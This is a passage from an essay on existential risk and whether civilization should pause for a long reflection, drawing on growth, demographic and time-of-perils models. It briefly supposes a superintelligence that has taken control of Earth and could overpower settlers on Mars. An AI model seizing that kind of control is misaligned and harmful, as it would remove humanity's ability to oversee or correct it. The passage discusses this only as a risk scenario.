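| 100 years | 59% | 54% |
| 1,000 years | 24% | 11% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 34,000 | Practically zero |

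Halting progress for a decade adds less than one or two percentage points of existential risk, which better preparation could easily offset. A 1,000-year halt would need to improve the future enormously to justify the risk it adds.

In this example, waiting for the danger to pass before stopping technological progress would take more than 1,000 years. After the peak, the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year in the long run, and it would have to reach one in 95,000 a year for a 10,000-year reflection to have a nine in ten chance of success. By then, potential consumption would be billions of times higher than today. This is not a forecast, but it shows how slowly wealth alone would bring safety in the example.

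Technology can also grow too slowly to prevent catastrophe. If it grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if the power were greater than 5. Linear growth, which has a power of 1, would make catastrophe certain.

Deliberation might provide some of the reduction in risk that growth produces in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that a permanent increase in technology affects safety policy much as a proportional fall in the discount rate would. In their example, once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, halving the discount rate would eventually cut the hazard rate by roughly 40 percent. Deliberation that persuaded people to care more about the future could have that effect, though a single improvement in attitudes would not keep reducing the risk as continued growth does.

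### When the danger comes from discovery

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft was confused by the claim that faster growth reduces total risk. The commenter expected faster growth to shorten the risky period but raise the risk in each year, leaving the total about the same. That is what happens if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them.

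Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk by letting the hazard rate increase with the pace of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Moving faster through a given range of technology means more danger per year but fewer years. With policy fixed, the total changes in proportion to v raised to the power ζ − 1:

- If ζ is below 1, speeding up lowers total risk. At ζ = 0.5, doubling the pace cuts it by about 29 percent.
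- If ζ is 1, the pace makes no difference.
- If ζ is above 1, speeding up raises total risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the pace doubles it.

A complete stop is the safest choice in all three cases because it avoids all the later discoveries. This is consistent with the earlier result about stagnation, which assumed that existing technology stays dangerous. Here, a civilization that has stopped inventing is perfectly safe by assumption.

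The economist Charles Jones's 2016 model, which he compares to Russian roulette, assumes that the pace of progress makes no difference. As Clancy explains in *When technology goes bad*, each round of innovation in the model makes people richer by a constant proportion but has a small chance of killing everyone. If people tire of extra consumption quickly enough, they eventually become so rich that another round isn't worth the risk, and they stop. Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI and got the stopping times of four and a half and 40 years described earlier.

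In the roulette model, a civilization can stop inventing during a long reflection without adding to its existential risk. But the pause doesn't reduce the total risk either if the civilization later makes the same inventions at the same risk. The total falls only if it stops inventing permanently or if the pause makes later inventions safer.

Policy can change how the speed of development affects risk. Faster development makes each year more dangerous, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety that year. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration in the 2024 model reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 5, given the example's other values. Before the spending begins, the threshold is still 1, and the main example places today's world in this earlier period.

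Trammell and Aschenbrenner also caution that protecting against several dangers at once is unusually cheap in the model. Testing wastewater for new pathogens can protect against many simultaneous experiments and cost no more than protecting against one, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

The real world has both kinds of risk, which the 2025 version considers together. Its central result, quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), is that total risk can be lowest at a finite pace of experimentation if transition risk rises more than proportionally with that pace. The risk-minimizing pace is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

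The safest pace of progress depends on how much risk comes from existing technology and how much from new discoveries. Suppose that existing technology adds a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that new discoveries add another 0.1 percent a year at today's pace, with this second risk rising with the square of the pace. The progress now made in one year carries a risk of 0.2 percent. At half speed, the same progress would take two years and carry a risk of 0.25 percent. At double speed the risk would also be 0.25 percent, so today's pace is the safest. But if discoveries added 0.9 percent a year at today's pace, the safest pace would be a third of today's, and slowing to it would cut the risk of making the same progress from 1 percent to 0.6 percent.

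The newsletter concludes that the only way to reduce long-term risk is to move faster. The result it quotes doesn't support this. If the pace that minimizes risk is above zero, then stopping permanently isn't the safest choice, but the safest pace could still be much slower than the present one.

### Objections to the growth argument

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments balance consumption against safety well, even if they discount the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that actual policy is far from optimal by that standard. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

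Clancy presents broader evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2 percent of US patents to more than 10 percent, and one study found that the cost of complying with major US social regulations rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. But most of this spending protects people from ordinary illness, accidents and pollution. A country that gives up a dangerous technology shares the benefit with everyone, unlike one that pays for a new drug and gets most of the benefit itself.

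If policy does not respond to technology, faster progress can be disastrous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule, described earlier, faster progress can reduce the chance of surviving forever to zero. They reply that slowing down helps only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They state the condition fairly, but they do not show that the real failure falls short of that threshold.

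Shulman's other objection, in the discussion of the early draft, is that fear of rivals drives dangerous spending more than low consumption does. A government that expects an attack may build weapons however rich its citizens are, and greater wealth lets it build more of them. The growth model has a single planner, so it cannot represent this rivalry. One could reply that rich countries have more to lose from war and therefore more reason to negotiate, but this depends on whether they can trust one another, which growth alone doesn't ensure.

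Thorstad doubts the link between wealth and safety for a different reason. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, he considers Aschenbrenner's original Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level. But he objects that danger comes from consumption in the model, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth, so giving up consumption might do little to reduce them.

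Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism because danger in it rises directly with technology. This answers part of the objection, but the model still assumes that a society can more than offset each new danger by spending its extra wealth on safety. If the cost of defending against engineered pathogens grew faster than the economy, that assumption would fail, and society could lower the risk only by giving up ever more consumption. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in his first draft that an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

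Snodin and Holness-Tofts, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, examined that draft and found some common objections weak but others strong enough that readers should not change their views much because of it. The newer versions cover transition risk more fully but leave out rivalry.

### Advancing only some technologies

The models mostly assume that all technology speeds up or slows down together, but real policy need not work that way. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested flattening the curve of risk by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues. The commenter also doubted that speeding up would help if the peak in risk ahead were very high, as it might be with advanced AI. Under the state-risk model, a civilization that must eventually cross that peak is safer crossing it quickly, but it may be able to lower the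 peak first.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of technological progress. McAleese describes a broader policy of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety. He expects the necessary coordination to be difficult.

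Clean energy shows how selective progress can work. Clancy describes a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which researchers prefer to improve fossil fuels because more people buy them, so renewable energy falls further behind. A carbon tax and research subsidies can reverse this, and once renewable energy becomes cheaper, the government may no longer need to intervene. Intervening later is more expensive because the gap keeps growing. But if a dangerous technology has no good substitute, safety may require permanently slower growth.

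### Which kinds of deferral the argument reaches

The case against stagnation applies most strongly to halting nearly all research while serious dangers remain, especially for centuries. It applies much less to postponing space settlement or a constitution for the galaxy, because people could keep inventing vaccines and better ways to prevent war. MacAskill's original long reflection would avoid most of the problem, if people can reach that stage, because it begins only after humanity is safe.

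A ban on one technology is not stagnation either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument does not oppose regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth leads to safety in their model. A ban on superintelligence could still slow progress elsewhere by denying researchers its help. Ord's estimates imply a risk of 0.077 percent a year from dangers other than AI. If the ban doubled the time needed to pass through those dangers from 50 to 100 years, the extra time would reduce the chance of survival by about four percent. If building superintelligence now carried a 10 percent risk, the ban would improve the overall chance of survival if it reduced that risk to below about 6.5 percent.

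To reduce risk, a slowdown has to make time for something useful, such as safety research. Gan separates state risk from transition risk in the AI scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Rules that lengthen development from 18 months to 30 would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because developers would spend longer with each dangerous system. But a year's pause at the start, with computing power for research moved to safety work, would lower the chance to 15 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

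*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a middle course for cases where people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A regulator caps how far developers can expand the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what developers privately learn or how much they care about harm to others. Waiting can also give people time to build institutions and find technical protections. The main drawback of waiting in the model is delayed benefits, so a regulator facing a yearly risk of catastrophe from existing technology would also have to account for that risk when setting the cap.

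## Decline of population, institutions and judgement during a long wait

When MacAskill proposed a 10,000-year reflection, he took for granted that the people who finish it would be about as numerous, well organized and clear-headed as those who begin it. A civilization that declined during the reflection might face a higher hazard rate, make a worse decision at the end, or both.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

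About two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is too low to keep the population from eventually shrinking. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) follow the UN's central projection to 2100, then assume that every country converges on a fertility rate that is already normal somewhere. The world had around 140 million births in 2022, and the table shows when the yearly number would fall to much lower levels.

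| Children per woman | Where this was normal in 2023 | Births fall below 20 million a year | Below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 |

The world last had ten million births a year in about 800 BC. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance that fertility will stay below replacement until 2300, though nobody can be sure it will stay low for centuries. They also looked at 27 countries with good records where the average number of children women had over their lifetimes had dropped below 1.9. In none of them has it since risen above two. Morris's review of their 2025 book *After the Spike*, published under the same title, quotes their view that nobody yet knows how to stabilize a shrinking population.

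A smaller population matters for progress because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A builder who checks a right angle with Pythagoras's theorem leaves the theorem intact for everyone else, so more people tend to produce more ideas for all to share. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what happens when the number of people falls. With typical estimates of research productivity, knowledge in his model grows at the yearly rate

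g = αN/A³

Here N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. Dividing by A³ accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If the population shrinks by a steady proportion η each year, growth fades so quickly that income per person levels off at (1 + 3g₀/η)^(1/3) times its present level, where g₀ is today's growth rate. If g₀ and η are both 1 percent, people end up about 60 percent richer than today, or up to 90 percent richer with other plausible values. With a constant population, progress would continue forever, but ever more slowly.

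The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge also decayed at a steady rate, living standards would fall. Jones mentions Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, and Flinders Island, where a small population died out. The economist who drew attention to these cases thought such losses unimportant for the world as a whole, but a 10,000-year reflection would give them much more time to occur.

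### What depopulation does to risk and to the decision

An end to progress could leave the world stuck at a dangerous level of technology without anyone having chosen to stop. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the hazard rate peaks after 25 years of 2 percent growth, when technology is roughly 65 percent above today's level. The economy in Jones's model levels off close to that point. The two models measure different things, so the match is only suggestive, but it illustrates MacAskill's worry about stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2023) describes this as a worry about a prolonged period of high existential risk.

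A small population would also find some defences harder to afford. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million. Geruso and Spears calculate that, at equal incomes, a 0.1 percent tax on the larger population would raise more than a 50 percent tax on the smaller one. They leave aside threats that depend on how many people are alive. A smaller population would have fewer people able to engineer a pathogen and fewer able to make a vaccine, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Deliberation would more clearly suffer, because a smaller population can support fewer specialists, including the philosophers, economists and engineers on whom Ord's long reflection would depend. The decision would therefore improve more slowly.

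A civilization might also wait too long to decide what to do about its population. In one of Jones's examples, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year while productivity growth gradually slows from 2 percent. If society adopts the best policy early enough, population and knowledge both start growing again and never stop. Once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1 percent, even the best policy leads to a shrinking population and stagnation, because knowledge is so plentiful relative to people that another child's ideas add almost nothing. By the example's numbers, this point arrives after about 260 years, when the population has fallen by nearly three-quarters. By then, the model's ideal planner prefers the shrinking path, but a civilization that waited three centuries would have lost an option it had at the start.

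Fertility might recover without any policy if groups with large families came to make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears doubt this will happen, because fertility in such groups has been falling and many of the children raised in them leave. They cite a simulation in which the process takes about 700 years to have a major effect worldwide. A recovery that slow would come too late to help a reflection lasting three centuries, but early in one lasting 10,000 years. For the longest reflections, low fertility is therefore less of a danger than whatever might happen while the population is small.

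### Whether AI researchers remove the problem

Jones says AI could make his model's predictions wrong, because machines could supply the ideas that a smaller population would not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that technology could advance as much in the decade after AI research effort matches human effort as it otherwise would in 300 years. Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks would prevent this. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones expects that the research steps hardest to improve will limit the whole process, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

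Offsetting depopulation with AI is much easier than using AI to cause explosive growth. If the number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year, AI has to replace only that 1 percent to keep total research effort constant. Bottlenecks would prevent this only if some essential step always needed people, because the number of people would then limit the pace of research again.

The answer also depends on what the civilization has postponed. In the technologically advanced world MacAskill imagines, a shortage of researchers is unlikely. But a civilization that banned advanced AI before it could do research, and kept the ban for centuries, would have given up the most promising remedy for such a shortage. The plan by Scher and colleagues would at least leave existing models in use. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a later ban of that kind would preserve much research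 capacity.

AI may improve the decision less than it increases the supply of inventions. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption shrinks the range of topics they collectively study by 4.6 percent. It also reduces engagement between scientists by 22 percent and shifts work towards the areas richest in data. There is very little data on which future is best, so that question could lose attention. But these figures describe current research habits, and a civilization devoted to reflection could direct its AI systems to neglected questions.

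### How long institutions last

A 10,000-year reflection would need rules and organizations that outlast any in history. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used survival analysis to study how the risk of a premodern state ending changed with its age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes their two databases, one of 324 states and the other of 291 political units. In both, the risk rose for about the first 200 years of a state's existence and then stayed roughly constant at a high level.

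Conquest, coups and droughts brought down many of these states. But the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that such shocks are often only triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite might weaken a state over two centuries, but they have not tested which of these matters most. Slower recovery is a related sign of weakness. The Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time.

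The data are rough. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an "end" can mean anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire also counts. Kemp left out 30 political units, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. An earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk of an empire ending did not change with its age.

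We could learn little about the lifespan of a world civilization even from perfect data on past states. Most of those states, unlike a world civilization, had neighbours who could conquer them but could also take in refugees, preserve knowledge and trade with whoever rebuilt. There is also only one world civilization, and nobody can say whether its age should be counted from the first cities, the industrial revolution or the founding of the United Nations. The end of a state was also not usually a catastrophe for humanity, and some collapses left most people better off because the states had been so unequal and predatory.

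The findings are more useful as evidence about the organizations that would have to keep a reflection going. If each lasted about 200 years, roughly the average for past states, responsibility for a 10,000-year wait would change hands some 50 times. If each change carried a 1 percent chance that the new rulers would abandon the wait and lock in their own values, the total chance of this happening would be about 40 percent. According to the University of Exeter, the societies that survived crises and lasted much longer had to reinvent themselves, so a plan that relied on one unchanging constitution would go against the historical record.

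### Collapse and recovery

A collapse during the wait would matter more if civilization could not recover. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that survivors of a very severe disaster would probably rebuild, and he wants to leave easily mined coal in the ground partly so that they could industrialize again. Kemp is more pessimistic. According to his publisher's summary of *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin, 2025), he thinks a future collapse would probably be global, swift and irreversible because today's systems are so fast and interconnected. He also finds that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient, which suggests that the risk depends partly on how a civilization governs itself while it waits.

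Past recoveries offer some support for MacAskill. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's observation that the United States had far more success rebuilding Japan and Germany after the Second World War than building states from scratch. Countries with a long history of statehood seem better at reform and reconstruction, even after a regime falls. But both countries had outside help, which would not be available after a global collapse.

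Institutional decline mainly raises the hazard rate. A failing government may lose control of its weapons or laboratories, or stop paying for early warning of pandemics. A civilization recovering from collapse would also face old dangers again, as in the example of a world reset to 1924. Collapse could make the eventual decision worse if it destroyed records of what earlier generations had learned, but a change of rulers might improve the decision by removing people who had suppressed debate.

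### Thinking without competition

A civilization could keep its population and institutions and still become worse at reasoning. Some critics of the long reflection expect this because they think practical consequences keep beliefs accurate. Hunters who misunderstand their prey go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt. Solving such problems also teaches people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome evidence, which helps them in moral philosophy. A reflection that ruled out war, economic growth and expansion into space would remove much of this pressure, but people would still adopt beliefs because they are pleasant, signal loyalty or are risky to reject, whether or not they are true.

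Ending growth could also give people a motive to argue dishonestly. When total wealth is fixed, one group can gain only at another's expense, and people can use moral arguments to claim a larger share. MacAskill would guard against this by keeping many different societies and letting people move between them, since migration gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in. The critics answer that a society can attract migrants while living off its neighbours, or while having so few children that it would vanish without immigration. MacAskill also suggests limiting how populous any one country may become, which could force the most attractive societies to turn people away.

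Hanson has a broader worry, which he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs it from a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson argues that competition between species does more to produce well-adapted life than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the past few centuries, the number of distinct cultures has fallen sharply, and fewer of them fail because there is less war and famine. Norms still change quickly within each culture, but little now removes the harmful changes. Low fertility fits this pattern, since it has spread through nearly every culture even though it shrinks them. A long reflection under shared global rules would probably weaken selection between cultures further.

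Such drift could raise the hazard rate if people lost the habits that keep a society safe, and it could also make the eventual decision worse. But Hanson's argument is about which cultures survive, not which have good values. Cruelty has often helped conquerors, and a society does not become morally better by outgrowing its neighbours. A reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that unrestrained competition would be worse than the reflection he criticizes. Its main example comes from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of human minds copied into software. If owners could edit these minds and economic pressure favoured the most productive ones, the minds' values might soon have little in common with ours.

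People can also correct errors in their thinking without competition. Mathematicians have made progress for centuries on questions with no military or commercial use, because a proof can show that a popular belief is wrong. Moral philosophy has counterexamples and tests of consistency, but nothing as decisive as a proof, so the critics' argument is stronger there.

Another reply is that a long reflection need not ban growth. MacAskill's version forbids only irreversible steps, so people could go on inventing, trading and competing on Earth. This is a good answer for a reflection lasting a few centuries, but over longer periods growth would run into physical limits. At 2 percent a year, an economy becomes about 400 million times larger in 1,000 years, and in 10,000 years the factor exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Settling space would not remove these limits, because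 the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A civilization that needs growth to think clearly will therefore have to find a substitute eventually.

How much drift damages the decision depends on how fast it works compared with deliberation. In the earlier example, deciding now would secure 60 percent of attainable value, and deliberation removes half of the remaining shortfall every century. If drift destroyed 10 percent of the value secured so far each century, the share would level off at about 87 percent, after which waiting longer would add risk without improving the decision. Waiting would reduce the share from the start only if drift destroyed more than about 37 percent per century.

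## Whether securing safety first removes the objection

Ord and MacAskill's plan puts existential security before the long reflection, so the waiting would begin only after most of the danger had passed. Extending today's risk over 10,000 years to argue that humanity would perish during the reflection therefore misdescribes their plan. But this reply works only if risk can fall very low and stay there, people can tell when it has done so, and a safe civilization loses little else by waiting.

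### How low the risk must be

Suppose a period of reflection counts as low-risk if its total risk of existential catastrophe is no more than 1 percent. The table gives the highest constant yearly risk that meets this standard and compares it with the 0.18 percent a year implied by Ord's estimate for this century.

| Length of the reflection | Highest yearly rate | Reduction from Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
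| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 18 times |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 180 times |
| 10,000 years | 1 in a million | 1,800 times |
| A million years | 1 in 100 million | 180,000 times |

One in a million per year is one in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's upper limit for all natural risks combined. If natural risk is that high, it would use up the whole allowance for a 10,000-year reflection, leaving none for human-made risk.

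Waiting can be the better choice and still carry a large risk. If deciding now would secure 60 percent of attainable value and deciding after 10,000 years would secure all of it, waiting is better as long as the annual risk of perishing is below about one in 20,000. At one in 50,000, waiting is still the better choice, but the civilization would have an 18 percent chance of perishing before it decided.

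Permanent security requires the risk per century to keep falling. In one of Ord's examples, the risk starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth every century, which gives humanity a slightly better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. To keep the total risk over all time to 1 percent, the risk would have to start at 0.1 percent per century and fall at the same rate. Ord doesn't think this would take ever greater effort, because knowledge and institutions built in one century can keep lowering the risk in later ones.

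### Thorstad's model

The time of perils hypothesis holds that today's high risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad makes the most developed case against it in *High risk, low reward*. He begins with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, so at a risk of 20 percent per century humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century's value, however high the risk is, because a civilization that survives this century still faces the same risk in every later one.

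He then adds a perilous period of N centuries, after which the risk per century drops to a lower level, q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the perilous period and cannot exceed fv. The second term covers the safe future. This term shrinks exponentially as the perilous period gets longer, and it is large only if q is very small. The table shows what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth, in units of the present century's value, when the risk during the perilous period is 20 percent per century. The second column gives the chance of getting through that period.

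| Perilous period | Chance of getting through | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's main result is that reducing risk today has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Both conditions matter for a long reflection too. In the last column, the later risk is low enough that 10,000 years of reflection would add little danger, but humanity would have only a one in three chance of surviving the five centuries of peril before it.

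Thorstad's distinction between cumulative risk and risk per period helps explain why lasting safety can sound easier than it is. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. Thorstad replies that this seemingly tiny cut would require a risk per century about 100,000 times lower than common estimates for this century. People alive today also have little control over most of the ten million centuries involved. A 10,000-year reflection is far less demanding, but its risk would also depend mostly on people who haven't been born yet.

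Civilization would have to reduce every existential danger together, since one that had eliminated engineered pandemics but not nuclear war would not be secure. Reducing one danger is also worth less while others remain. Thorstad re-examines an estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1 percent. The original calculation left out other threats to humanity, and in its most favourable version each year of life saved cost between 12.5 cents and $5. With a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the people saved from a pandemic would die in some other catastrophe.

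### Wisdom, wealth and space

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a steep fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who could still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall of several orders of magnitude, and he tries to estimate the most that unity could achieve. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. However, this limits only the growth in a government's motive, and risk could fall by a larger or smaller factor. A united world might have no wars between great powers, even if each government's concern for humanity had grown only modestly.

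Thorstad also criticizes the growth model in which richer societies spend more on safety. Besides the objections covered earlier, he argues that protecting against some dangers requires new technology that creates dangers of its own. For example, extra workers with existing tools could not stop a large asteroid. A machine that could deflect one away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Thorstad cites Ord's view that developing such machines would be a bad idea for this reason.

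Settling other planets is the third. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but these risks make up a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence in control of Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and people who could release a lethal pathogen on Earth could probably also get it to a nearby planet. He grants that settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but such settlements are many millennia in the future.

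Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humanity, like other species, would be more likely to survive if it were widely spread. War between planets would be difficult and pointless, and some settlements might cut themselves off from dangerous information. Even if only a few settlements lasted, humanity could have a long future.

How much this helps depends on whether the settlements' risks are independent. Suppose that each of five settlements has a 1 percent risk of destruction per century and that survivors always resettle any that are lost. If the risks are independent, all five would perish in the same century only about once in ten billion centuries. But if some danger has a 0.1 percent chance per century of reaching them all, the total risk can't fall below 0.1 percent per century, however many settlements there are. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges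 of Our Universe* that war and ideological conflict could spread between settlements until the expansion of space isolates neighbouring groups of galaxies from one another, in about 150 billion years.

Settlement might even add to the danger. Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, discussed in The Space Review, treats space settlement as an existential threat comparable to nuclear war and recommends postponing it for at least several centuries. Even if settlement would make civilization safer, people who want to reflect before they settle the stars cannot rely on distant settlements to protect them in the meantime.

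### New technology and AI

Carl Shulman gives the most concrete case that risk could fall to almost nothing within a few centuries. In a 2022 comment that EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces, he lists several developments that would work together:

- Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop biological attacks.
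- Countries outside a nuclear war would be able to survive the nuclear winter that followed.
- Local production would shorten supply chains, so that an economy could regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space would survive local disasters.
- Well-aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI.
- AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman's list partly answers Thorstad's general argument that if technology has made the world dangerous, more powerful technology should be expected to make it more dangerous. Technology can favour defence as well as attack. Clean air and sealed buildings, for example, would protect against pathogens that nobody has designed yet. The supply of dangerous inventions may also run out. But the list doesn't show how low the risk would go, and permanent enforcement by AI would itself come close to the kind of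 lock-in that a reflection is supposed to avoid.

AI is also the largest gap in Thorstad's case. AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complex for the paper. His conclusion therefore applies only to routes to safety that don't depend on AI. If superintelligence arrives before those routes have made the world safe, humanity may have to consider the AI route first.

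Such a system would not age or lose interest between elections, so it could avoid some of the decline that threatens human institutions. But everyone would depend on it. The standard for a 10,000-year reflection would require the total risk from all dangers, including the system failing disastrously or falling under a tyrant's control, to stay below one in a million a year.

### Whether a modest chance of safety is enough

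Some philosophers reply to Thorstad that the time of perils hypothesis can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. Suppose, in his own model, that there is a 1 percent chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent per century, and a 99 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the hopeful case were impossible. To show that reducing existential risk has little value, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is extremely improbable, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

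Thorstad answers that a strong claim about the distant future needs substantial support before it deserves even a 1 percent probability. We can easily think up other unlikely possibilities with huge stakes, and some of them would justify the opposite policy. This is a fair warning against inventing probabilities. But Shulman's list describes ways risk could fall, and people have an obvious motive to pursue them, so giving the claim a probability of at least a few percent seems reasonable.

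A chance of reaching safety can justify working towards it, but a long wait carries little risk only if the danger has almost certainly passed. If a civilization has a 1 percent chance of being safe, and otherwise faces a risk of 20 percent per century, its chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection is also about 1 percent. A 50 percent chance of safety would easily justify a large effort to reduce risk, but waiting would still put about half the future at stake.

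### Knowing that security has arrived

A civilization could gain this confidence from its record of survival only very slowly. By the one in ten test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to the fossil record, surviving for 1,000 years rules out yearly risks above about one in 430, and surviving for 10,000 years rules out those above about one in 4,300. To rule out yearly risks above one in a million, a civilization would have to survive for about 2.3 million years, far longer than the reflection it was hoping to begin.

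Near misses can reveal a mistake much sooner. Suppose there are on average 100 serious near misses for every existential catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, people should see about one near miss per decade, so a century without any would be strong evidence that the rate is lower. But at a rate of one in a million a year, they should expect only one near miss every 10,000 years, and confirming that the rate was so low would take more than 20,000 years of observation. Some dangers may also give no warning before the first disaster.

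The assessors would therefore have to rely mostly on their understanding of each danger, and could examine only the dangers they knew about. A careful survey of threats in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. Suppose experts conclude that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million a year, but there is a 5 percent chance that they have overlooked something and the true risk is one in a thousand a year. The chance of catastrophe during a 10,000-year reflection is then about 6 percent instead of 1 percent. About five of those six percentage points come from the possibility that the experts are wrong, so reducing the known dangers further would hardly help.

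Ord suggests that technology may reach a ceiling beyond which no new risks appear. A civilization that had discovered almost everything could then be much more confident in its safety, but only after surviving all the discoveries along the way. It could instead stop research early to avoid new dangers, but it would then know less about which natural or existing dangers it had missed.

People don't need to be certain they are safe before they start reflecting, provided they can stop early. They could treat their security as provisional, keep looking for unknown dangers, and go back to reducing risk whenever their estimate of it rose. This would help with dangers that develop over decades, but not with a disaster that came without warning. A sensible first commitment would therefore last no longer than people can trust their assessment of the risk. A few centuries would be much easier to defend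 than 10,000 years.

### What a safe civilization loses by waiting

Even a perfectly safe civilization would lose something by delaying. Bostrom argued in 2003 that postponing space settlement wastes resources on an astronomical scale, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be around 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

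Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or centuries wastes only a tiny share of what they offer, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, the time lost to a 10,000-year reflection matters as much as about a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk.

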